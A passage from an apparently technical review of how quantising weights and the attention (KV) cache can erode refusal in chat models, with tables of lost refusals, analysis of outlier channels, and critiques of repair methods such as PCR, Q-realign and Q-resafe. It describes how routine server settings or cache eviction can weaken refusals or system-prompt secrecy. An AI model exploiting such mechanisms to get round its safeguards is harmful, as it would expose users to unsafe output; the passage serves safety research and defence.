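To separate these explanations, someone could quantise the model from before unlearning, convert it back to 16 bits and add the unlearning update without rounding it. If the model still reproduced the text it was meant to forget, the surrounding rounding error would explain why the update failed. Otherwise, erasure of the update would be the better explanation.

Prosvirnin and colleagues offer a possible example of erasure outside unlearning. They tested a version of Qwen3-4B whose weights had been edited to remove refusal. At 4 bits its danger-recognition score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and they suggest that rounding partly erased the edit. Its behaviour changed little. Harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of about nine replies, and a keyword test found no refusals at either precision.

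### Does this apply to safety training?

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAQ* that ordinary quantisation methods disproportionately corrupt the small weight changes that post-training makes to a base model, because these methods are designed to reproduce the final weights without reference to the base model. Their method chooses quantised weights that preserve the signs and overall direction of those changes. In a pilot with an 8-bit floating-point format, it restored a trained writing style that standard quantisation had weakened. This supports the idea that rounding can damage what post-training adds, but the pilot tested style rather than refusal.

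The audits found no general collapse in refusal among 4-bit chat models, and some refuse more than their originals. If 4-bit rounding simply erased safety training, these models would behave more like their base models and refuse less. Safety training may change weights more than unlearning does, because developers of unlearning methods deliberately keep their changes small.

Kaya's matched perturbations test erasure more specifically. If a chat model's weight and its base model's weight round to the same value, the real 4-bit build loses the difference between them. The sign-reversed build doubles that difference, because W − E puts each weight twice as far from its rounded value. Erasure therefore predicts that rounding will weaken refusal and that reversing the error will strengthen it. Qwen2.5-3B's estimates fit this prediction, but Llama-3.2-3B's went the opposite way, so erasure could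 explain at most one of the two shifts.

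## Quantising the attention cache

Rounding the attention cache (the key-value or KV cache) can also make a model stop refusing some requests, even when its weights are unchanged from the developer's release. Programs that run language models often round the cache to save memory. The rounding is a server setting, so checking only the downloaded model would not reveal it.

### What the cache stores

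At each layer, a model turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To choose the next token, it compares the latest query with the keys of all the tokens so far and uses the results to mix their values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the comparisons into shares that add up to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the reply grows, so the server stores them instead of recalculating them.

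The attention cache gets large. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) gives its size as 128 KiB per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B. One Llama conversation of 16,384 tokens therefore needs 2 GiB, and eight at once need 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights. According to NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache*, an 8-bit cache takes about half the memory of a 16-bit one, and operators can use it with or without quantised weights. A single option sets the cache format in vLLM, a popular server program.

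### Refusals lost at low precision

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. The prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and the instruction-following test IFEval, plus 63 of their own. They rounded the keys and values, left the weights at 16 bits and used greedy decoding. The WildGuard classifier labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

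The main measure is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the model complies with after its cache is quantised. The table gives this share for AdvBench, along with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Refusals lost, 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Perplexity, 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.5 | 6.6 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.9 | 7.5 | 62.1 |
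| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.5 | 44,985 | 69,767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.4 | 7.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.0 | 10.3 | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
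| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.7 | 4.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.7 | 4.1 | 13.5 |

The models failed at very different precisions. Gemma-2-9B kept almost all its refusals until 2 bits, while Qwen2.5-7B was already failing at 6 bits, where its perplexity reached 1,803 and the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. The larger Qwen model tolerated much lower precision, but according to an appendix, its test gave each channel a separate scale, which would make it less demanding than the 7B model's test.

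Xu and colleagues call the loss of refusals silent because perplexity doesn't reveal it. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But most of the large losses in the table came with large rises in perplexity. When DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini lost about half their refusals at 3 bits, their perplexity rose ninefold and fivefold. At 2 bits, every model's perplexity rose about tenfold or more. Of the large losses, Yi-1.5-9B's at 3 bits came closest to being silent. Its perplexity rose 26% while its overall refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%.

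### Lost refusals and gained refusals

The share of lost refusals counts flips in one direction only. Converting the published percentages into counts shows how many refusals each model gained:

| Model and test | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit, AdvBench | 50 | 44 | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 3-bit, AdvBench | 56 | 58 | 63.1% | 63.5% |
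| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit, HarmBench | 25 | 61 | 65.3% | 76.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit, AdvBench | 96 | 6 | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit, AdvBench | 252 | 12 | 93.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit, AdvBench | 465 | 2 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

New refusals nearly offset Mistral-7B's 15.2% loss. It lost 50 refusals and gained 44, which is no clear net shift. Llama-3.1-8B lost 12% of its original HarmBench refusals but refused far more of the benchmark's prompts than before. That doesn't make it safer, because at the same precision it also refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 7.6%. The losses in the last three rows are large whether or not new refusals are counted.

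At 2 bits, the models refused more harmless prompts and complied with more unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before quantisation. The eleven models refused between 48% and 99% of harmless prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

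Some of these labels may instead describe broken text. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B apparently refused 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts but only 10.0% of harmful AdvBench ones. Its perplexity was near 45,000, so it probably wrote neither sensible refusals nor usable instructions. Yet human labellers, whose rules counted gibberish as refusal, put its loss of refusal on AdvBench at 90.5%, which is hard to reconcile with that perplexity. The model had clearly stopped refusing normally, but it is unclear how much usable harmful content it wrote.

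Garbled text can also hide compliance. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 16 requests when only its keys were rounded to 3 bits, but WildGuard classified its replies to the same requests as refusals when its values were rounded too. The replies with only the keys rounded averaged 1,137 characters and were fluent as measured by the original model. Those with both rounded averaged 76 characters and were much less coherent, so Xu and colleagues think WildGuard misclassified garbled text as refusals.

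### 8-bit caches in a working server

vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* describes two 8-bit floating-point formats, E4M3 and E5M2. Both space their values further apart as the numbers get larger, and E5M2 gives up precision to cover a wider range. Near 100, E4M3 can store 96, 104 and 112, while E5M2 can store only 96 and 112.

Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with the 8-bit floating-point format E4M3 and 69 with E5M2, another 8-bit floating-point format. In their simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit rounding lost only 0.2% of refusals. An ordinary server setting can therefore weaken refusal in at least this model, but Qwen2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models and the only one they tested in vLLM.

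Other researchers have found that an 8-bit floating-point cache also damages this model's general abilities. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.31 to 78.2 with this cache, but fell to 6.59 when the first layer's cache stayed at 16 bits. But a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 solved 68.4% of 500 problems with a 16-bit cache and 67.0% with an 8-bit one, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

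Quantising the cache can change individual answers even when average performance stays the same. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that an 8-bit floating-point cache changed whether one model's answer was correct on 3.36% of requests, with no meaningful change in accuracy. Reordering the requests alone changed about half as many. Audits of refusal may need to allow for this variation as well as variation from sampling.

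### How one wide channel can erase another

Each position in a key or value vector is called a channel. Some channels, known as outliers, contain much larger numbers than the rest. If an outlier shares a scale with other channels, it sets the step size for all of them.

Suppose one channel spans 20 units and another, which matters for refusal, spans 1. Four bits give 15 steps, so on a shared scale each step is 20/15 = 1.33 units. The second channel's whole range fits inside one step, so quantisation removes most of its information. If the second channel had its own scale, each step would be 1/15 = 0.067 units.

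Xu and colleagues express the benefit of separate scales as

reduction in squared error = 1 − (average Rₛ²) / R²

where R is the widest channel's range and Rₛ is the range of each channel that matters for refusal. In the example, separate scales remove 1 − 1/400, or 99.75%, of the squared error in the second channel. If that channel spanned 18 units instead of 1, they would remove only 19%.

They also argue that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to this noise than the model's activations as a whole. Perplexity depends on all the activations, while refusal depends on a few directions. If those directions carry 1% of the average signal but receive the average amount of noise, their signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times worse. The arithmetic is correct, but Xu and colleagues assume the 1% figure without measuring it. They chose it to explain why refusal fails before perplexity does,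 but Mistral-7B, their best example of this, had almost no net loss of refusal.

The outliers are well documented. Qwen2.5 models add a fixed number, or bias, to each channel of a key, and *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found biases as large as 402 in a small Qwen model. A shared 4-bit scale covering a range of 402 has steps of about 27, which would round the values in most ordinary channels to the same number. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B the largest key channel is more than 250 times the median, compared with about 10 times or less in Mistral. With a plain 4-bit cache, Qwen's perplexity was 18,079 and its multiple-choice answers were no better than guesses.

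These studies independently confirm that Qwen2.5-7B breaks, although they didn't measure refusal. They also suggest a simpler explanation than the one in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which treats the first layer as where this model concentrates its safety. Rounding that layer alone removes most refusals, but the layer contains the extreme keys, and damaging it also disrupts ordinary language. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the layer has a special role in refusal.

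### Diagnosing and protecting a model

Xu and colleagues turn their theory into a test called per-channel reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

They calculate it at the layer where rounding loses the most refusals. In Mistral-7B, rounding the fourth layer to 3 bits lost 34.2% of refusals with a shared scale and 7.9% with separate ones, so its PCR is 77%. They use PCR to describe three types of failure:

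- Outliers crush safety. The channels that matter for refusal are narrow, and separate scales rescue them. PCR is high.
- Outliers carry safety. The channels that matter are themselves wide, so separate scales help little. PCR is low.
- Damage spreads over many layers. Repairing one layer isn't enough, whatever its PCR.

The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of graphics-processor time and has four steps:

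1. Round each layer's cache separately, using at least 50 prompts, and find the layer that loses the most refusals.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals on their own. Four or more above 20% suggest that the damage is spread out.
3. Calculate PCR at the worst layer, normally with 20 prompts.
4. Choose a remedy. If PCR is below 30%, keep the worst layers at 16 bits. If it is above 70% and few layers are affected, give each group of 64 channels its own scale. In other cases, combine the two.

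The remedies often worked well on AdvBench:

| Model | Bits | Remedy | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
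| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |

Keeping more layers at 16 bits can preserve fewer refusals. Qwen still lost 5.8% of its refusals with its first four layers at 16 bits, three times as many as with only the first two.

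The evidence that PCR identifies the right remedy is weaker than the evidence that the remedies work. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 50%, so the second type of failure has no clear example. Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B had similar scores (54.5% and 50.0%) but received opposite remedies. When Xu and colleagues recalculated Qwen's PCR on all of AdvBench, they got 74.2%. Their rule prescribes groups of 64 for that score, but this remedy barely helped Qwen, leaving 88.2% of its refusals lost. Twenty prompts can also be far too few to measure PCR reliably, since Mistral-7B's score ranged from 0% to 100% across repeated samples of that size.

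The evidence for finer scales is stronger. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, reduced the losses in every case where there were any. With KIVI, Gemma-2-9B's overall refusal rate at 2 bits was 96.1% instead of 8.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's at 4 bits was 85.8% instead of 10.0%. Because these are overall rates, the improvement isn't just a product of counting lost refusals. But PCR didn't reliably predict how much KIVI would help. DeepSeek-7B had a high PCR of 87.5%, yet KIVI prevented only 22% of its losses at 2 bits.

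Rotating the keys and values to spread out outliers prevented all of Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits but increased Qwen2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests reduced Mistral-7B's losses at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, perhaps by widening its margins. At 2 bits, the same prompt increased losses in four of nine models.

vLLM already lets operators apply the remedy that worked for Qwen, which is to leave chosen layers unquantised. Finer scales may be harder to get, because the vLLM documentation has listed a single scale per tensor, shared by all the tensor's channels, as a current limitation of its 8-bit cache.

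### Deleting cache entries

Servers can also shrink the cache by deleting entries, which is called eviction. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed about 2,000 tokens of filler before each harmful request to Qwen2.5-3B, then kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. The refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword matching, but stayed at about 99% when measured by HarmBench's classifier. When the two methods disagreed, a human labeller agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases. Most of the apparent drop came from refusals in unusual words that the keywords missed, though on a second set of prompts the rate measured by the classifier also fell, by 4.5 points.

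*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that aggressive eviction weakens refusal, and proposes taking safety into account when choosing which tokens to keep. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that compression weakens some instructions faster than others. A model can therefore stop following an instruction to keep its system prompt secret while the prompt itself is still in the cache.

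### Rounding other activations

The choice of scale also matters when a tool rounds the inputs to every layer, as in W4A4 builds. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) used one fixed 8-bit scale for each set of activations. This added about as much error as rounding the weights to 4 bits, and builds with 8-bit weights and activations did worse at retrieval than builds with 4-bit weights and unrounded activations.

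Calculating a new scale for each token can avoid this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how far the predictions of two quantised builds of Qwen3-32B differed from the original's. The difference was 0.0055 for a build with 8-bit weights and activations, and 6.86 for a 4-bit AWQ build. The AWQ figure is so large that the build may have been faulty, but the 8-bit figure shows that rounding activations needn't do much damage.

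The little evidence on refusal loosely fits this pattern. Al Hakim and colleagues found that dynamic 8-bit floating-point rounding barely changed Gemma-7B's share of safe English replies (92.4%, compared with 92.9% at full precision). In the same tests, SmoothQuant's fixed scales broke Gemma-7B but not Llama or Qwen.

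## Methods for keeping or restoring refusal

If rounding the cache causes a model to lose refusals, keeping a few cache layers at 16 bits can prevent the loss. If rounding the weights is the cause, developers can instead prepare the full-precision model beforehand, choose the rounding to preserve refusal, or repair the quantised model afterwards. Researchers report large gains at each stage, but much of the improvement seems to come from extra safety training or extra storage rather than from what is new in each method.

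### Refinement before quantisation

Liu and colleagues start with the full-precision model. They give it 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples, then ten steps of zeroth-order refinement. This kind of training uses only the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) and doesn't calculate gradients through the network. Each step works like this:

1. Draw a random direction v, with one value from a bell curve for each weight.
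2. Measure the safety loss f at θ + βv and at θ − βv, where θ is the current set of weights and β is a small number.
3. Estimate the gradient from the difference: g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β
4. Move the weights a short distance in the direction of −g.

If β is 0.001 and the loss is 0.50 at θ + βv and 0.46 at θ − βv, the slope along v is (0.50 − 0.46) / 0.002 = 20. The step therefore moves the weights towards θ − βv, where the loss was lower.

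Over many random directions, these steps reduce the average loss in the neighbourhood of θ rather than the loss at θ alone:

average of f(θ + βv) ≈ f(θ) + (β²/2) × C

C, the total curvature, measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around θ. Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.10, but a typical neighbour of the first has a loss of 0.12 and a typical neighbour of the second has a loss of 0.50. Ordinary training doesn't directly favour either set, while refinement favours the first because its neighbours are safer. Liu and colleagues tried values of β from 0.0001 to 0.003, a range that covers the typical size of a 4-bit rounding error in a model like Llama 3.

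The table separates the effect of the two stages. The last three columns give attack success rates after 4-bit weight quantisation (W4A16).

| Model | Stage | Full precision, HarmBench classifier | W4A16, HarmBench classifier | W4A16, Llama Guard 3 | W4A16, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 10.7% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | After 100 ordinary steps | 6.7% | 9.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
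| Llama-3-8B | After 10 refinement steps | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 29.7% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | After 100 ordinary steps | 11.0% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | After 10 refinement steps | 11.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

Ordinary safety training accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses. On the HarmBench classifier, it cut the quantised Llama model's harmful-response rate by 12.0 points, and refinement cut it by another 2.3. For Qwen, the reductions were 19.0 and 1.0 points. Ordinary training also narrowed the gap between Llama's quantised and full-precision rates from 10.3 points to 2.3, perhaps because it widened the margins of many refusals.

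Liu and colleagues tested whether refinement helps only because it adds ten training steps. They compared 110 ordinary steps with 100 ordinary steps plus 10 refinement steps. The attack success rate, averaged over the three measures, was lower with refinement under quantisation, weight noise and activation noise. So the type of step seems to matter as well as the number.

### Is the refined model really more robust?

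Other results make it doubtful that refinement works by finding safer neighbours. If it did, it should help most against random weight noise, which is what the method simulates. But at the noise level σ = 2, all three of Llama's attack success rates were identical before and after refinement, and perplexity changed only from 21.7101 to 21.7099. Ten steps can cover only a tiny fraction of the directions in a space with 8 billion dimensions, so they may hardly have changed the model's neighbourhood.

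Liu and colleagues also tried refining only a few layers of Llama. They chose the layers in three ways: by how much noise and rounding in each layer raised the safety loss, by the Wanda pruning score, and by SNIP, a pruning score that multiplies each weight by its gradient.

| Layers refined | Full precision, HarmBench classifier | W4A16, HarmBench classifier | W4A16, Llama Guard 3 | W4A16, refusal phrases |
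|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 9.0% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| All | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Most sensitive to noise and rounding | 7.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Chosen by SNIP | 7.0% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 7.0% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

At full precision, the last three models had the same attack success rate and almost the same perplexity (9.4227 to 9.4229). After quantisation, their attack success rates ranged from 9.0% to 13.7%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for their method of choosing layers, although refining every layer worked better under W4A16.

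Another explanation is that refinement changed the rounding error. Even a very small edit moves some stored values by a full quantisation step. With enough of these changes, two nearly identical models would have different error patterns, which could raise or lower refusal. If so, refining all the layers may have improved refusal by chance. The gain on the HarmBench classifier is also only about seven replies out of 300.

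A fair control would be to take the model after its 100 ordinary steps, make many random edits of the same size as the refinement, quantise each version and measure the spread of attack success rates. If refinement improves robustness, the refined model should have a lower attack success rate than most of the randomly edited versions.

Refinement took about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for ordinary training, and used about a third as much peak memory. It left Llama's average benchmark accuracy at 66.5%, after ordinary training had lowered it from 67.8%. Liu and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain from safety training could reflect a general reluctance to answer.

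### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

A tool can also leave the weights that matter most for safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues call their version critical weight protection. For each weight, they calculate

safety score = I(safety) − β × I(general)

A weight's importance, I, is the average squared gradient of the loss, so it is large when a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. The method computes I(safety) from 128 AdvBench requests and I(general) from 128 ordinary instructions. β, which is set to 1, controls how much general importance counts against a weight. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantises the rest with 4-bit AWQ.

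The table gives the share of safe replies on MultiJail, along with results for 8-bit LLM.int8() from the same study.

| Model | Language | Full precision | 8-bit LLM.int8() | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
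| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 28.3% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

Preserving weights can't by itself explain some of these gains. Llama gave safe replies to 15.2% of the Korean requests at full precision, but to 66.1% when quantised with this method. The method rounds the weights that matter more for general tasks than for safety, which might make the model more likely to refuse. An unnoticed difference in how the two versions were run could also explain the increase. The safety tests contain no harmless requests, so they can't show whether the protected model refuses more of those too.

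Protecting more weights didn't consistently help either. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, Llama's attack success rate was 7.3% with 60% of weights protected, 7.0% with 40% and 6.7% with 20%. These differences amount to only one or two replies, but they don't suggest that the larger share is needed.

Keeping protected weights at 16 bits takes a lot of storage. If 60% of weights are protected and the other 40% are stored at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting scales or a record of which weights are protected. The average is 8.8 bits with 40% protected and 6.4 bits with 20%. The main version therefore takes more space than an 8-bit build.

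8 bits looks like the better choice for keeping the original model's behaviour, since LLM.int8() stayed within 4 points of full precision in every row of the table. Protecting 20% of the weights could be useful for someone with enough memory for 6 or 7 bits per weight but not 8. But at that setting, Llama's SafetyBench accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 76.5% at full precision and 76.0% with LLM.int8().

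### Contrasting the chat model with its base

Another approach changes what the quantisation tool tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from OSTQuant, a tool that rotates and rescales weights and activations so that they round more accurately. These transformations cancel out at full precision, so the tool can adjust them without retraining the model. Wee and colleagues choose them by minimising

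loss = D(chat, quantised) − α × D(base, quantised)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of token probabilities differs from another. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model. The second term pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. The value of α is 0.75.

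Pushing the quantised model away from the base model can make it refuse more often than the chat model does. Suppose there are only two possible opening tokens, and the chat model chooses the refusing one 80% of the time and the base model 20%. A quantised model that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −0.62, but one that refuses 99% of the time has a lower, and therefore better, loss of −1.96. Wee and colleagues state that an exact match is optimal when α is 1 and the loss covers every token, but the same example contradicts this.

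In their own tests, perplexity reached 69,031 with α at 1 and no restriction to selected tokens. Restricting the push to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43. This prevented a collapse, but the build could still overshoot more mildly and refuse too much.

The measured gains are small. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on SafetyBench at full precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, it scored 57.5% with OSTQuant's usual loss and 60.1% with the contrastive loss. The gains were 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The 60.1% score is the best of ten settings that Wee and colleagues tried on the same benchmark, and the average across those settings was 58.6%, a gain of about 1 point.

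SafetyBench is also a multiple-choice test, so it measures refusal poorly. Wee and colleagues also measured attack success on AdvBench for Qwen2-7B, and report that their build did best on the two tests combined. That result is more relevant, but it covers only one model.

It is also unclear how much this loss relates to refusal. The calibration data is 128 samples of Wikipedia text, on which chat and base models probably differ more in style than in safety. The method may preserve post-training changes in general, much like DAQ, which keeps their direction.

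The method increased the time needed to optimise Llama-2-7B on one graphics processor from 22 to 26 minutes, and the finished build runs no slower. Llama 3.1's average score on 11 ordinary tasks rose from 65.3% to 65.5%, while Llama 2's fell from 60.2% to 59.1%. The method requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

### Using quantisation to undo fine-tuning damage

People often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, which can weaken refusal before the model is quantised. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) try to restore refusal during quantisation, without repeating the fine-tuning.

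The method needs the chat model from before fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model, and a set of harmless and harmful prompts. It doesn't need example refusals. It works in two stages:

1. For each layer of the original chat model, train a simple classifier, or probe, to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. The probe gives each prompt a score z = w·h + b, where h is the average activation and w and b are learned.
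2. Quantise the fine-tuned model while adjusting how the tool scales and clips its numbers. On harmless prompts, keep each layer's output close to its value before quantisation. On harmful prompts, minimise log(1 + e^(−z)), which pushes the activations towards the side that the probe labels harmful.

A harmful prompt with a score of −3 adds 3.05 to the loss, one with a score of 0 adds 0.69, and one with a score of 3 adds 0.05. The tool therefore focuses on harmful prompts that the fine-tuned model no longer separates from harmless ones.

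Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with different shares of harmful examples, then tested it on AdvBench requests. The table gives the share of harmful replies:

| Harmful share of the training data | Fine-tuned model | Best of four other defences | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 15.0% | 8.7% |
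| 15% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 51.0% | 19.6% | 11.0% |

This is a substantial gain with little loss of accuracy. The average MMLU score was 47.2%, compared with 47.9% for the fine-tuned model. Tan and colleagues report that the repair takes under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. But MMLU doesn't test over-refusal, and a loss function that pushes activations towards "harmful" could easily affect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

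Q-realign in effect uses the quantisation settings as a small set of trainable parameters to repair a fine-tuned model's unsafe behaviour, rather than damage from rounding. Its builds use 8-bit weights and activations, and rounding at that precision usually changes refusal little. Tan and colleagues kept the other defences at 16 bits, so a plain 8-bit build of the fine-tuned model would be a useful control, though it would probably be about as unsafe as the fine-tuned model.

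Developers could also repair the fine-tuned model first and quantise it afterwards. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) change the weights to make harmful answers less likely, while avoiding directions that would reduce performance on the task the model has learned. With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of harmful replies on AdvBench to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best competing method. They also report that the repaired models tolerate weight perturbations better, which is encouraging but less direct evidence than a test on quantised models.

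### Repairing a finished build

Q-resafe, the method that Chen and colleagues propose alongside their audit, trains a build after quantisation. It uses the original model as the teacher:

1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the build. Mark the original's reply as preferred and the build's as rejected.
2. Calculate each weight's SNIP score, and select the highest-scoring 60% as safety-critical.
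3. Train the build on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, changing only the selected weights. Repeat the selection from time to time, because the important weights change during training.
4. Round the changes to the build's own format, so that it stays at low precision.

No one has to write example refusals or label the replies. But the method assumes that the original model's reply is better, which won't be true for every prompt.

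Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that training could change in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

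The repair clearly worked on this test. Chen and colleagues select weights partly to avoid harming the model's usefulness, but in the table, updating more weights improved both safety and conversation, so the selection mainly saves time. Comparing the selection with a random 60% of weights would show whether the SNIP score contributes anything.

Ordinary preference training restored refusal as well as Q-resafe did but took more GPU time. On a QLoRA build, both methods reduced the attack success rate to 2.4%, ordinary preference training in 3.8 GPU hours and Q-resafe in 1.2. On an LLM-QAT build, ordinary preference training reached 1.5% in 9.6 GPU hours, and Q-resafe reached 1.6% in 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning was much less effective, with rates of 26.9% on the QLoRA build and 12.4% on the LLM-QAT build. The preference pairs seem to account for the gain in safety, and the other parts of Q-resafe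 reduce the GPU time needed.

Most of these builds had lost refusal through training on new data rather than rounding. Chen and colleagues also repaired models quantised in three formats that need no training. The attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 5.2% with LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4, another 4-bit format. The starting rates are surprisingly high, since other audits found that LLM.int8() hardly changes refusal. The repair may also be correcting something else about the set-up.

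The repair was less complete at lower precision, leaving attack success rates of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits, compared with 0.3% for the original model.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues skipped the training and kept the critical weights at 16 bits, much as Al Hakim and colleagues do. At one sampling setting, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time on the original Llama 2, 30.6% on the protected version, 35.5% on an 8-bit AWQ build and 37.1% on 4-bit AWQ. This is the only result here in which protection restores the original's behaviour better than 8-bit quantisation does, but it depends on this audit's unusually poor 8-bit AWQ results.

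### How the methods compare

No two of these studies used the same model, format and test, so their headline numbers can't be ranked. It is more informative to compare each method with the nearest simple alternative:

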